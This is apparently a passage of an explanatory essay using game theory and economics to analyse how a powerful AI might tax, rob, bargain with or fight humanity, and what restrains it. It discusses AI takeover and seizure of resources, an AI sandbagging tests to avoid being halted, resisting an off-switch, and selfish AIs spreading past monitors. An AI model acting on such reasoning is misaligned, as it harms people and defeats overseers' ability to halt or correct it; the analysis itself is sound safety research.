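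This works only if people would be better off under the rival than staying home and being robbed of everything. Thompson suggests that a rival might take less because it has little use for zinc, is kinder, or is better at stealing. The rivals also have to compete rather than agree to treat people equally badly.

People also have to be able to leave. Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, notes that a boycott can restrain a strong party that stays in one place if its weaker partners can move away. It fails when the strong can travel and the weak can't, because refusing to deal with a robber doesn't stop him from coming back. An AI might be very mobile, since software can run wherever there are suitable computers. People can take their skills and some of their tools with them, but they can't move a mine or a field.

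### How patient does the AI have to be?

In Thompson's third situation, people have nowhere else to go, and the single AI or coalition of AIs that rules them can do what it likes. Olson's stationary bandit is most relevant here, because such a ruler may still choose to tax people instead of taking everything.

The choice depends on how much the AI values the future. Economists measure this with a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much next year's payoff counts today. With a discount factor of 0.9, 100 units next year are worth as much as 90 now. Call the discount factor δ, and let

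- S be what the AI gains by seizing everything once;
- T be what it gains each year from taxing people;
- s be what it gains each year after a seizure, when people have little reason to produce.

Taxing for ever is worth T + δT + δ²T + …, which adds up to T / (1 − δ). Seizing is worth S in the first year and s in every later year, or S + δs / (1 − δ). The AI does at least as well by taxing if

T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ).

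Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δ(S − s), and rearranging this gives the patience condition:

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

The numerator is what the AI gives up this year by taxing instead of seizing, and the denominator is how much its income falls after a seizure. The same condition applies when people can flee, except that T is the gain from skimming and s is what the AI gets after they have left.

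Suppose seizing everything yields 100 units at first and 5 a year afterwards, while taxing yields 40 a year. Taxing is worth more if the AI's discount factor is above 60 / 95, or about 0.63. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values taxing at 400 and seizing at 145, so it taxes. One with a discount factor of 0.5 values taxing at 80 and seizing at 105, so it seizes.

An agent doesn't need much patience to meet a threshold of 0.63, and Thompson expects an AI to be very patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But an AI that could live for ever may still expect to lose power soon, as Olson's insecure dictators do. Suppose it cares about next year as much as this year, but thinks there is a 40 per cent chance each year that someone will shut it down or a rival will overthrow it. If it expects nothing after losing power, its effective discount factor is 0.6,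 which is below the threshold, so it seizes everything.

Some researchers hope that AI systems that care only about the near future will be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that such a system, if powerful, would take resources in an especially harmful way, because it would not care about ruining its tax base. That seems right about an AI that can already overpower everyone, but the researchers hope that a short-sighted AI would be less likely to reach that position.

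He also suggests that a patient AI might limit its own power, for instance by fixing its tax rate, so that people would invest more and it would have more to tax. But people would have to believe that the AI would keep to the limit. Olson points out that nobody can enforce an absolute ruler's promises, because by definition no judge can overrule him.

### When the AI can run the mines itself

The patience condition assumes that an AI earns little after it seizes everything. Suppose it can run the seized mines and power stations with its own machines and make 90 units a year instead of 5. The threshold becomes 60 / 10, or 6, and since a discount factor can't be higher than 1, no amount of patience makes taxing the better choice. Seizing gives the AI 100 units instead of 40 in the first year and 90 instead of 40 in every year after that.

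This breaks an assumption of Thompson's model. He takes it that seizing everything once yields the most, then taxing, then a year's income after a seizure, and that paying people yields the least. In symbols, with E for the gain from paying, this is S > T > s > E. When s is 90 and T is 40, s is no longer below T. Thompson's result depends on that part of the ordering, as the threshold shows when S stays at 100 and T at 40:

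| Yearly income after a seizure (s) | Discount factor needed for taxing to pay |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 40 or more | none is high enough |

Once s is larger than T, greater patience favors seizure, because a patient AI gives more weight to the years of higher income that follow a war. With a discount factor of 0.5, seizing is worth 190 units and taxing 80, so a one-off loss of more than 110 units from fighting and damage would deter the AI. With a discount factor of 0.95, seizing is worth 1,810 and taxing 800, so the loss would have to be more than 1,010.

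Thompson gives two reasons for expecting s to stay low. The first is comparative advantage, since the AI might leave the zinc to people and save its processing power for interstellar engineering or designing tiny machines. The second is that a seizure may permanently destroy some of the labour and equipment people use to produce.

Comparative advantage isn't enough to support Thompson's argument. An automated mine might use very little processing power once the AI had designed it, and people's work, like that of the horses, could have some value but less than the cost of their upkeep. Avoiding the destruction of labour and equipment is a stronger reason to trade in the short run, but an AI that is good at engineering could rebuild what it destroyed.

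Governments that can get most of their revenue from mineral exports, such as Angola's, are a mild human example. They need few people to keep the money coming in, are under less pressure to collect taxes from their citizens, and tend to build poor state institutions. Olson describes a more extreme case among hunter-gatherers, who had little reason to keep slaves because captives produced too little beyond their own food to be worth guarding. The hunter-gatherers' way of life also gave others little reason to conquer them, but people today have mines and power stations that an AI could use without human help.

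The income an AI could get by seizing everything can also rise over time. An AI that depends on human miners this year may have its own mining machines in ten years. In that case, it would do best to tax people until the machines were nearly ready and then seize everything. However long it expected to exist, its interest in human output would last only about ten years. Like the subjects of an ageing king with no heir, people who saw this coming would stop investing before the seizure.

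Thompson concludes that an AI will take everything only if punishment, flight and patience all fail to restrain it. This doesn't account for whether the AI needs people. If it doesn't need them, punishment could still restrain it, but patience can't. Flight can't either if the AI earns more from what people leave behind than it did by taking only a share.

### Payment in advance

In Thompson's fourth situation, the AI deals with people only once, perhaps because many AIs have an uncertain claim to the same zinc. It has no reason to protect next year's output because it doesn't expect to get any of it. Thompson's solution comes from Leeson's study of trade in late nineteenth-century west central Africa.

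Caravans there travelled inland to collect ivory, beeswax and wild rubber for European exporters. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people. It was usually better armed than the villages it visited, because the traders controlled the supply of guns, and it could leave for the coast before anyone caught up with it. The villagers couldn't easily move or defend themselves, but they could decide how much to produce. Leeson (2005) describes how they kept very few goods that anyone could steal, so a caravan would find almost nothing worth taking after a long and expensive journey. If the traders wanted ivory, they had to pay first and wait for the villagers to collect it. Villagers also demanded tribute from visiting traders, which Leeson interprets as a charge for the risk of dealing with them.

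In Thompson's version, people move first. If they produce a large surplus of zinc, the AI steals it. If they produce only enough for themselves, the AI can steal that small amount, ignore them and do something else, or pay now for zinc that they will deliver later. Let E be the value of the zinc to the AI after paying for it, and I the value of whatever it would do if it ignored them. Because the zinc arrives later, the AI multiplies E by a discount factor β, which covers the wait. It pays in advance if βE ≥ I, or

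β ≥ I / E.

If the zinc is worth 50 units to the AI and the alternative is worth 30, the AI needs a discount factor of at least 0.6 to make the deal. If the alternative is worth 45, it needs at least 0.9. If the alternative is worth more than 50, it never makes the deal.

People deliver the zinc because the AI would otherwise come and take what little they have. Unlike in the taxing case, the AI has to wait for only one delivery. People's weakness also helps them here, because even a very strong AI can't take zinc that nobody has made yet.

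But an AI can take other things. Thompson's AI can steal zinc, but it can't take the mine, the land or the power supply, or produce zinc itself. The caravans likewise needed villagers to collect beeswax and rubber, but they could also take people. Traders still profited from slaves after Portuguese Angola banned the slave trade in 1836, and one traveller reported that some caravan leaders let their men loot the countryside for food and slaves. Leeson's evidence comes largely from about 20 European travellers, many of them traders themselves. It supports the claim that villagers could sometimes get robbers to trade instead, but having little to steal did not always protect them.

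### How well would people live?

Thompson's claim is that people could avoid the worst outcome, which is a long way from claiming that they would live well. Their position in the four situations is as follows:

| Situation | If the AI holds back | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| People can punish the AI | It pays them for their zinc | It steals, because punishing it would cost too much |
| People can move to a rival AI | It takes part of their output every year, and they stay | They lose everything once, then move and pay the rival |
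| One AI has them trapped | It taxes them every year, and they have no say | It takes everything now and whatever they make later |
| The AI deals with them once | It pays in advance, and they deliver | It ignores them, and they live on what they make for themselves |

Thompson says that people's welfare gets worse from each situation to the next. His payoffs don't quite show this, because people who receive payment in advance get the best result available in their game, while people who pay taxes do not. The two results are hard to compare because one game lasts for a single deal and the other goes on forever. But the villagers' strategy clearly has the disadvantage that they have to stay poor enough that robbing them isn't worthwhile.

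Taxed people may not be much better off. A ruler with no rivals raises taxes until a higher rate would bring him less. Thompson admits that this situation includes slavery. A patient AI that owned people would give them food, health care and education if this increased what it could get out of them over time, and it would avoid torture if torture reduced their output. By the same reasoning, it would have no use for anyone whose upkeep cost more than their work was worth, such as the old and the very ill. People in this position might keep some resources but would have few choices, so the AI's self-interest would constrain it only weakly.

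Thompson also considers an AI that supplies all its own needs. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, although it might still do great harm as a side effect, for instance through pollution. People might then pay it to stop, and he argues that the worse the harm, the greater their incentive to find a way to pay. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a reason to think it might steal anyway, since a self-sufficient AI could still use people's land and energy. And however much people wanted to pay, they would need something the AI wanted and could not simply take.

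## If conflict is wasteful, who gains from the bargain?

Because fighting is wasteful, a strong AI and the people it threatens both have a reason to settle. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational opponents ever fail to settle. If both sides know that a war will bring them losses, they could agree now to divide what they are fighting over in the way they expect the war to divide it, and avoid those losses. He therefore thinks it isn't enough to answer that leaders expect to win more than they lose, or that no world government stops them.

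Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1, such as a piece of land that they can divide however they like. A would win a war with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A the equivalent of a and costs B the equivalent of b. A expects p − a from a war, so it prefers any settlement that gives it more than that. B expects 1 − p − b, so it prefers any settlement that leaves A with less than p + b. Both therefore prefer peace if

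p − a < A's share < p + b.

This range is a + b wide, so some peaceful deal exists whenever fighting is costly. In an even contest that costs each side 0.1, A's share can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. If A is far stronger and wins 98 times in 100, and a war costs A 0.01 and B 0.02, the range runs from 0.97 to 1. B then keeps at most 3 per cent, and it might accept nothing, because its 2 per cent chance of winning is worth no more than the cost of fighting.

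What each side owned before the dispute does not affect the bargaining range. If people began with 90 per cent of the world's resources and faced an AI as strong as A, a peaceful settlement would still leave them with 3 per cent or less. Fearon's argument gives such an AI a reason to negotiate, but no reason to leave people more than it must.

The rules of bargaining decide where in the range the two sides settle. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) works through a case in which one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. That side concedes just enough to stop the other from fighting and keeps everything that peace saves. Making the offer is worth an extra 0.2 in the even contest but only 0.03 in the lopsided one, so even a very favourable procedure would do little for the weaker side.

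### Why bargains fail

Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and may gain by lying about them. Suppose B makes the only offer, each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, and B can't tell whether A would win half the time or nine times in ten. A weak A would accept 0.4, but a strong A would hold out for 0.8. If B offers 0.8, A accepts either way and B keeps 0.2. If B offers 0.4, it keeps 0.6 when A is weak, but a strong A fights and B's expected gain is zero. B thinks A is equally likely to be weak or strong, so the low offer is worth 0.3 on average. That is more than 0.2, so B makes the low offer and accepts a 50 per cent risk of war.

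If A is strong, it would like to tell B so, but it would make the same claim if it were weak. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the theory, explains that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the sides have private information about their military strength, even if they can sign a binding treaty. To stop weak parties from exaggerating, the procedure has to make claims of strength risky. If the only secret is how much each side minds fighting, the problem is smaller, because a mediator can propose a division in proportion to strength that every side will prefer to war.

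Baliga and Sjöström also describe a model in which war becomes more likely as it becomes more damaging. Each side can try to seize something and commit itself to not backing down. The more damaging a war would be, the more the other side will concede to avoid it, and the more tempting the seizure becomes. But sometimes both sides try this at once, neither can back down, and they go to war.

Powell doubts that hidden information is enough to explain why wars happen. After Hitler occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia in 1939, Britain grew more certain of what he wanted and more willing to fight him. If ignorance had been the main obstacle to a settlement, learning more about his aims should have made it easier to reach one.

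Powell's alternative is a *commitment problem*, in which a party can't make a believable promise because it will later gain by breaking it. This can cause a war even when neither side has secrets. He traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. The following example shows how such a shift can lead to war.

Suppose people and an AI are dividing a pot worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. If they fight now, the winner takes both pots. People would win with probability 0.8, and any war costs each side 0.1, so fighting now is worth 1.5 to people and 0.3 to the AI. Both would prefer a peaceful deal that gave people between 1.5 and 1.7 of the total of 2. But by next year people's chance of winning will have dropped to 0.1, and the AI will then concede no more than 0.2, whatever it promises today. People therefore attack now, because waiting would get them at most 1.2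 even if the AI gave them all of this year's pot.

If people's chance of winning were going to drop only to 0.7, the AI would have to give them at least 0.6 next year to avoid a war. Adding this year's pot would bring their total to at least 1.6, so they would wait.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this explanation leaves out how fighting removes the commitment problem. The example assumes that one war settles everything, but bombing a data centre would not settle everything if another company could train a similar system a year later.

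A concession can also cause the shift in power. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave. The payment makes the other side richer and more dangerous, so it can demand more. They add that a series of small, short-term deals may still avoid war if power grows smoothly with wealth. Such deals are less helpful if one concession, such as access to a new data centre, could produce a sudden jump in ability.

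### Goldstein's case for expecting trouble

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that both kinds of failure are unusually likely between people and AIs whose goals conflict with ours and whose power is roughly equal to ours. His argument doesn't cover much stronger systems, because the stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap in power widens, and a fight in which it loses almost nothing needs no strategic explanation.

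People and AIs would find it hard to agree on who would win a war between them. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win, and the two sides have no earlier wars to learn from. Wars between humans may be a poor guide, because much of the fighting might be over computer networks, and biological weapons that kill people would do nothing to software. Goldstein admits that both sides might make the same guess even if the winner is hard to predict. But they may analyse evidence very differently, and he expects many people to be overconfident. For example, anyone who assumes that an AI will always be a docile tool would put humanity's chance of winning at 100% and see no reason to bargain.

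He also expects large shifts in power. AI systems improve, sometimes suddenly, as developers give them more data and computing power, and they can help design their successors. People might attack before the AI grew stronger, or the AI might anticipate this and attack first. Some of the obvious terms of a bargain would also shift power, since accepting an off-switch would weaken the AI and winning a limited right to improve itself would strengthen it.

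Goldstein also worries about how far a war would spread once it began. In his example, two sides score 0.4 each if both limit the war and 0.1 each if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each will hold back only if it expects the other to, so they need limits that both can recognise without much discussion. Human enemies have often used borders, rivers and the distinction between soldiers and civilians. But an AI may have no civilians or cities for us to spare in return for ours, and its data centres may be inside our cities.

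His remedies follow from these causes. To reduce disagreement about strength, he thinks people should measure AI capabilities better, study how AIs work internally and run war games. To slow the shift in power, they should cap the growth of capabilities and limit the use of AI to improve AI. To create recognisable limits, they could separate civilian from military AIs, publish a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster, or even give AIs a territory such as Antarctica. He also suggests more trade, property rights for AIs and a place for them in democratic institutions.

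Capping capabilities addresses the commitment problem most directly, but Goldstein considers it one of the hardest bargains to reach, because the AI would be agreeing to stay weak. People would have a much better chance of imposing a cap while they were clearly the stronger side. Better measurement would help the two sides agree on who would win, but if they agreed that the AI would, they would quickly reach a settlement close to the lopsided one.

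### Better than war, worse than before

A settlement can be better for people than war and still leave them worse off than if AI had never existed. Aydin Mohseni (2026) builds a model based on this difference in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. Mohseni uses the word for a relationship that leaves people better off than they were before AI and the AI better off than it would be without people. He asks how long such a relationship could last as AI becomes more capable.

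People and the AI divide one unit of resources, such as land and energy. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest. For now, suppose the AI does not care about people and gives them resources only because it needs their help. The AI is fully productive only if people get a minimum share, which supports the labour, institutions and infrastructure it relies on. Let this sustaining share be 0.1.

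If people get less than that, the AI has to work without their help and can produce only a fraction θ of what it would otherwise make from the same resources. This fraction, the AI's *independence*, is 0 if it can do nothing without people and 1 if it doesn't need them.

Let K be what the AI could make from all the resources at full productivity. If it cooperates and gives people a share x, it keeps K(1 − x). If it takes everything and works alone, it makes only a fraction θ of the full amount, or θK. Cooperation is better for the AI only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so it would give people a share of at most 1 − θ.

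AI makes resources more productive in people's hands, so people can manage with less than they once had. If resources become four times as productive, people with a quarter of them are as well off as they were when they had everything. Exchange can therefore leave both sides better off only if 1 − θ is more than 0.25, so independence (θ) must be below 0.75.

| Independence | Largest share the AI would give up | What exchange can do for people |
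|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Leave them better off than before AI |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Leave them better off than before AI |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Give them a deal, but one worse than life before AI |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | Nothing, because their help costs the AI more than it is worth |

K cancels out of this calculation, so a brilliant AI that can't run a chip factory without people has the same reason to pay them as a mediocre one. Mohseni concludes that we should monitor how much of an AI's labour, chips and power still depends on people, as well as how clever it is.

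Higher human productivity extends the limit, but only up to a point. If resources became ten times as productive, people would need a tenth of them, and exchange could work until independence reached 0.9. At a hundred times the productivity, the limit would still be 0.9, because the AI would have to give people the sustaining share of 0.1 to get any help.

Some biological partnerships between very unequal partners appear stable, such as the one between cells and their mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy. Mohseni replies that such partnerships tend to last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work. Domestic animals survive on their owners' terms, which is not what people hope for from a partnership with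 AI.

### Who has the stronger hand?

Low independence makes a good deal for people possible but doesn't guarantee one. If the AI holds all the bargaining power, it gives people only the sustaining share, or the least that keeps them from walking away if that is more. Mohseni measures human welfare on a scale where people scored 0.63 before AI. If resources become four times as productive but people get only a tenth of them, they score 0.33, about half as much. They would accept this if refusing left them with even less, and it could happen even if the AI depended on them completely. Thompson's taxing AI similarly needs its subjects to keep working but not to live well.

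Mohseni illustrates this with an example in which an AI gradually becomes more capable, more independent and better at bargaining. People in this example need a third of the resources, so exchange could in principle keep them above their old position until the AI's independence reached about 0.67. Instead, they fall below it at about 0.34, because the AI's growing bargaining power lets it keep more of the gains. He also tried more than 16,000 combinations of the model's parameters. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62 per cent of them, but when the AI did not care about people at all, the two sides reached one in only 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

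People may also have leverage because they can do damage. Let γ be the output the AI would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of K. Exchange and threats together can keep people above their old position only if

1 − θ + γ > 0.25.

If the AI's independence is 0.9, people's help provides 0.1 of the required leverage, so they must also be able to destroy more than 15 per cent of the AI's potential output. If its independence is 1, they must be able to destroy more than 25 per cent.

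In Fearon's lopsided contest, if the same kind of threat raised the AI's cost of war from 0.01 to 0.3, the AI would settle for as little as 0.68 instead of insisting on 0.97. But a fixed amount of damage matters less as the AI grows. If people can destroy 30 units of output, they have enough leverage over a fully independent AI that could produce 100 units, but not over one that could produce 1,000. Mohseni doesn't count a peace based only on threats as mutualism, since the AI would be better off without people.

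### How much would the AI have to care?

If a fully independent AI has nothing to fear from people, it will keep them above their old position only if it cares about them. Mohseni represents this as *alignment*, the weight w, between 0 and 1, that the AI gives to human welfare. It gives the remaining weight, 1 − w, to its own goal. Letting people have a quarter of the resources costs the AI 0.25K in progress towards that goal and gives people a score of 0.63. Whatever the method of bargaining, the AI can do this and still gain by its own standards only if

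w > 0.25K / (0.25K + 0.63).

The weight w must be more than about 0.28 when K is 1, more than 0.80 when K is 10, and more than 0.975 when K is 100. A more capable AI gives up more of what it wants when it leaves people the same share, so it has to care more about them. These figures depend on how one compares a unit of human welfare with a unit of the AI's goal. The tendency for w to approach 1 as K grows doesn't depend on the units, but it does depend on the AI having an insatiable goal.

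The AI also has to care about people's real welfare. If training teaches it to value a measurable substitute, such as reported satisfaction, only the part of that substitute that tracks real welfare counts. In Mohseni's formula, an AI that puts a weight of 0.9 on a measure that is half welfare and half constant behaves like one that puts a weight of about 0.82 on real welfare.

### Competing suppliers and competing AIs

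An AI may need human help without needing any particular human. Suppose it needs chips, and either of two identical towns can make them. Each town would rather supply the chips cheaply than lose the contract, so they undercut each other until the winner does no better than if it had refused to deal. Mohseni shows that this happens however badly the AI needs the chips. A group has leverage only if it controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, so the towns may need to negotiate together to have any.

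In one of Mohseni's calculations, a twentieth of the population controls what the AI depends on. Even if the AI gives human welfare no weight, this elite stays better off than before until the AI's independence reaches 0.92. At an independence of 0.5, everyone else needs the AI to give human welfare a weight of 0.81 to stay better off. This gap arises because Mohseni assumes that ordinary people are worse at bargaining and have more to lose from conflict. With the elite's advantages, they wouldn't need the AI to care about them at 0.5 either. Controls on computing hardware may therefore protect whoever holds them much better than they protect the public.

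If AIs bid against each other for human help, they would raise people's share to the same limit, 1 − θ, but no further. That limit falls to zero as the AIs become independent of people.

The AIs may also differ in how well they treat people. Suppose a caring variant leaves people a quarter of the resources it controls, and a selfish variant keeps everything. If variants grow in proportion to what they keep, the selfish one spreads unless penalties take at least a quarter of its resources on average. If monitors catch half the selfish AIs and confiscate 40 per cent of their resources, the average loss is 20 per cent, which is too little. Confiscating 60 per cent raises the average to 30 per cent, and the selfish variant dies out.

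AIs that monitor each other create a tipping point. Suppose they catch half of the selfish variants when those are rare, confiscate everything from the ones they catch, and get worse at detection as selfish monitors replace honest ones. The selfish variants then die out if they start below half of the population and take over if they start above it. Mohseni therefore wants monitors from outside the group they monitor. His penalties include developers retiring a system and customers leaving it, so markets might penalize some of the misconduct, but only if developers and customers noticed it and preferred a system that gave more away.

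### Getting a promise in time

Until AI becomes independent, people may be able to halt its development. Mohseni models this as a choice between keeping today's arrangement and continuing to a second period, when a more capable AI will bargain on new terms. People halt if they expect the new terms to be worse for them. Halting is often wasteful, because a more capable AI could produce enough to make both sides better off. As in Powell's theory of war, the AI would need to make a believable promise about how it will behave once it is stronger.

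An AI that cares somewhat about people can make this problem worse. In Mohseni's numerical example, an AI that didn't care about people led to wasteful halts in 65 per cent of the situations he considered. The figure rose to 86 per cent for an AI that gave human welfare a weight of 0.8, because people got a better deal in the first period and had more to lose by continuing. It fell to 43 per cent for a weight of 0.99 and to zero for a weight of 0.998.

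A mechanism that bound the AI to its promise would solve the problem, but it would have to keep working even if the AI later outthought the people enforcing it. The AI also has to agree to the terms, and people can get better ones while they can still halt it. Mohseni therefore argues for making such commitments early.

People also have to know when to halt an AI. If they will stop any AI that they know to be highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to perform badly in tests. Suppose continuing is worth 100 to it and a test has a 30 per cent chance of exposing the deception. It will hide its abilities if the drawbacks of doing so amount to less than 70 on the same scale. A well-meaning AI that wants to continue has the same reason to hide them, so catching an AI hiding its abilities would not show that it was hostile. Mohseni derives this result for a case in which highly capable AIs are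 rare enough that people carry on after an unimpressive test result. He advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

### What the model takes for granted

Mohseni proves what follows from different levels of independence, power and care, but not that AI will reach those levels. He assumes that, as AI becomes more capable,

- it becomes more independent of people;
- the damage people can do shrinks relative to what it can produce;
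- its bargaining power grows;
- people lose more if bargaining fails.

He also assumes that AIs that keep more resources spread faster. When he claims that the AI would need nearly perfect alignment, he assumes that its goal is insatiable.

The assumption that the AI will grow more independent of people seems the safest of these if machines eventually learn to do all human work and to build and maintain their own chip factories. Mohseni accepts that this assumption could fail if new tasks for people kept appearing. The damage people can do is harder to predict. It might grow along with the AI's output for some time if that output depended on a few large power stations, but it would shrink quickly if the AI spread its equipment over many places. The model also fixes total resources at one unit, so anything people keep is unavailable to the AI.

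### Cheap to leave alone

The fixed quantity of resources matters for an objection from Matthew Barnett, who also made the forecast about wages falling below subsistence. As Mohseni reports it, Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them, and that satisfying people who want only goods to consume takes few resources. An AI with plenty of resources elsewhere might leave them alone.

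Mohseni agrees that if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have, failed bargaining leaves people no worse off than before the AI existed. Exchange would still end, and people would not share in whatever the AI produced.

Whether an AI would seize people's property depends largely on its goal. Suppose it can make 1,000 units of what it wants from deserts and asteroids, and people's land and power stations would add another 20. Seizing them would use up 5 units. If the AI has no use for more than 100 units, the seizure would bring it no benefit, so it leaves people alone. If it always wants more, it would gain 15 units overall, so it takes everything. People would be safe from such an AI only if seizing their property used up more than 20 units, or if the AI cared enough about them to forgo the gain.

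Many goals would fall between these extremes, with each extra unit worth something but less than the one before. If the value of an extra unit to the AI falls as fast as the AI's capability rises, the alignment that people need from it no longer approaches perfection. Mohseni compares the two cases for AIs with high independence, strong bargaining power and the ability to do people great harm. The typical alignment required was 0.984 when the value of the AI's output grew with its capability, and 0.511 when it didn't. So an AI with more modest goals could treat people well while caring about them much less, though it would usually still have to care about them somewhat.

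Economic growth could similarly help by reducing the resources people need. If people's productivity rose as fast as the AI's capability, they would soon need far less than a quarter of the resources, and the necessary alignment would level off below 1. Mohseni doubts that this can continue indefinitely, because people need some land, food and energy however good their technology becomes. An AI could also outbid people for those things, which is the exception Smith admits.

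Even an AI with a modest goal might attack people who could threaten it. Powell describes a separate cause of war, in which permanently deterring an attack takes more resources than trying to eliminate the threat. Suppose guarding against people took 1 unit of resources a year, and removing the threat took 15 units once. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 would count the future guarding as 10 units and keep guarding. With a discount factor of 0.95, it would count the guarding as 20 units and attack. People's ability to do damage can improve their bargain, but it can also give an otherwise contented AI a reason to get rid of them.

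People may also value being able to correct the AI, as well as having goods to consume. If so, the AI has to care enough to let them, even if its goal is easy to satisfy. Mohseni considers an AI with nearly all the bargaining power, and people who would not give up all control for any increase in consumption. With one set of figures, people who have full control correct the AI half the time, and the AI accepts this only if its alignment is at least 0.5. If they always corrected it, the requirement would rise to about 0.67, because the AI would be giving up more of its goal.

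## Can repeated dealing and law hold a stronger party to its word?

Ordinary buyers and sellers also face a commitment problem. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) imagine a sale in a place without courts. Each party ends up with 3 units of value if both are honest, and 1 if they don't trade. A buyer who takes the goods without paying, or a seller who takes the money without handing over the goods, gets 5 and leaves the other with 0.

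The buyer does better by not paying, whatever the seller does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if the goods arrive, and 1 instead of 0 if they don't. The seller is in the same position, so they don't trade. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had cheated.

### Dealing more than once

The buyer has more reason to pay if she will want something from the same seller next week. Suppose he delivers until she cheats him and never delivers again after that. Paying gives her 3 every week. Cheating gives her 5 once and 1 in every later week. By the same arithmetic as for Thompson's taxing AI, honesty is at least as good for her if

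δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

Repeated dealing keeps two parties honest only if they don't know which deal will be their last. If they know there will be ten, neither has a reason to be honest in the tenth, because nothing follows it. Honesty in the ninth then earns no reward in the tenth, so they cheat in the ninth as well, and so on back to the first. An AI that expects to have its own mining machines in ten years knows roughly when it will make its last deal with human miners.

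Game theorists have a general result about repeated dealing. They call it the *folk theorem*, because many of them knew it before anyone published it. Let u₁ and u₂ be what the two parties get on average per round, and let v₁ and v₂ be what each can secure even if the other does its worst. For party 1, whose action is a₁ and whose opponent's action is a₂,

v₁ = min over a₂ of [max over a₁ of u₁(a₁, a₂)].

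So v₁ is the payoff party 1 gets when the opponent picks the action that hurts it most and party 1 responds as well as it can. Suppose the parties can reach an outcome, by some mix of actions, with payoffs u₁ > v₁ and u₂ > v₂. Then there is a level of patience, below 1, above which that outcome can last without outside enforcement, because each side would lose by departing from it. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) concludes that patient players can reach efficient outcomes even when nobody enforces their agreements.

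Repeated dealing can also sustain unfair outcomes. In the sale without courts, each party can secure a payoff of 1 by refusing to perform. Suppose the buyer pays for only two deliveries out of every three, and the seller tolerates this because the buyer will stop paying altogether if he objects. She then averages 3.67 and he averages 2. Both averages exceed 1, so if both parties are patient enough, this arrangement is as stable as honest trade.

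The theorem is discouraging for a much weaker party. If an AI can secure 97 of 100 units whatever people do, it will not stay in an arrangement that gives it less. Every lasting arrangement therefore leaves people at most 3 units, however patient both sides are. This is the same limit as in Fearon's lopsided contest.

People could get more if cooperation produced something that the AI couldn't get by force. Suppose the two sides can make 200 units together, but the AI can still secure only 97 without people's help. People could then receive up to 103, although deals much worse for them could also last. As in Mohseni's model, this limit falls as the AI becomes more independent. If it learned to make 190 by itself, people could receive at most 10.

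### What trust is worth

Honest trade raises the combined payoff of the buyer and seller from 2 to 6. If they don't trust each other, they may need an inspector, a guard and a lawyer. If these cost 3 units in total, the trade still goes ahead, but the parties keep only 1 of the 4 units it creates. If they cost 5, there is no trade. Trust therefore saves something on every deal and makes some deals possible that would otherwise not be worth the trouble. A deal as small as the one between the drivers in Dafoe and colleagues' lane-changing example can't cover the cost of guards and lawyers, so it depends entirely on trust.

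A powerful AI might not need to trust people much, because software can watch them constantly and check everything they deliver. It would have more reason to want people to trust it, because frightened people hide their goods, invest less and look for ways to switch the AI off. But their trust would matter little to an AI that no longer needed their goods and could stop them from switching it off.

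### Who is watching?

A strong party may treat a weak one well to protect its reputation with others. This works only if the others find out how it treats the weak party, expect similar treatment themselves, and can withhold something the strong party wants.

Suppose an AI could gain 50 units by robbing one town, and it trades with 30 other towns that each bring it 1 unit a year. If all 30 would hear about the robbery and stop trading for two years, the AI would lose 60 units, so it does better not to rob the town. If only 20 would hear about it, the AI would lose only 40, so it robs the town. A well-armed trading partner might hear about the robbery and keep trading, because it has learned only how the AI treats people who can't fight back.

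Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Inquisition in early modern Portugal. The Inquisition confiscated everything its victims owned and used the proceeds to find more victims. Many were wealthy merchants whom it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants who had lent money to a Portuguese trader could not recover it once the Inquisition had imprisoned him, so they became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants.

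The foreigners knew what was happening, feared for their own money and withdrew their trade, but the confiscations continued. The lost business hurt Portugal's merchants much more directly than it hurt the Inquisition, which was funded partly by what it seized and which the king and nobles could do little to stop. A bad reputation does little to restrain a strong party when someone else suffers the consequences.

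Salib and Goldstein also discuss the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who argued that neighbours in small, close-knit communities settle most disputes through informal norms and reputation, with little help from the law. They expect an economy that includes AIs to be large, complex and full of strangers, so they look to law instead.

### Why present law may lead to a fight

Under present law, an AI is its developer's property. The company may copy, retrain or delete it, and the police and courts will support the company against anyone who interferes. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, whose argument about war between people and AIs was discussed earlier, consider an AI whose goals partly conflict with its owner's. This AI can anticipate what people will do and has some chance of winning a fight with them.

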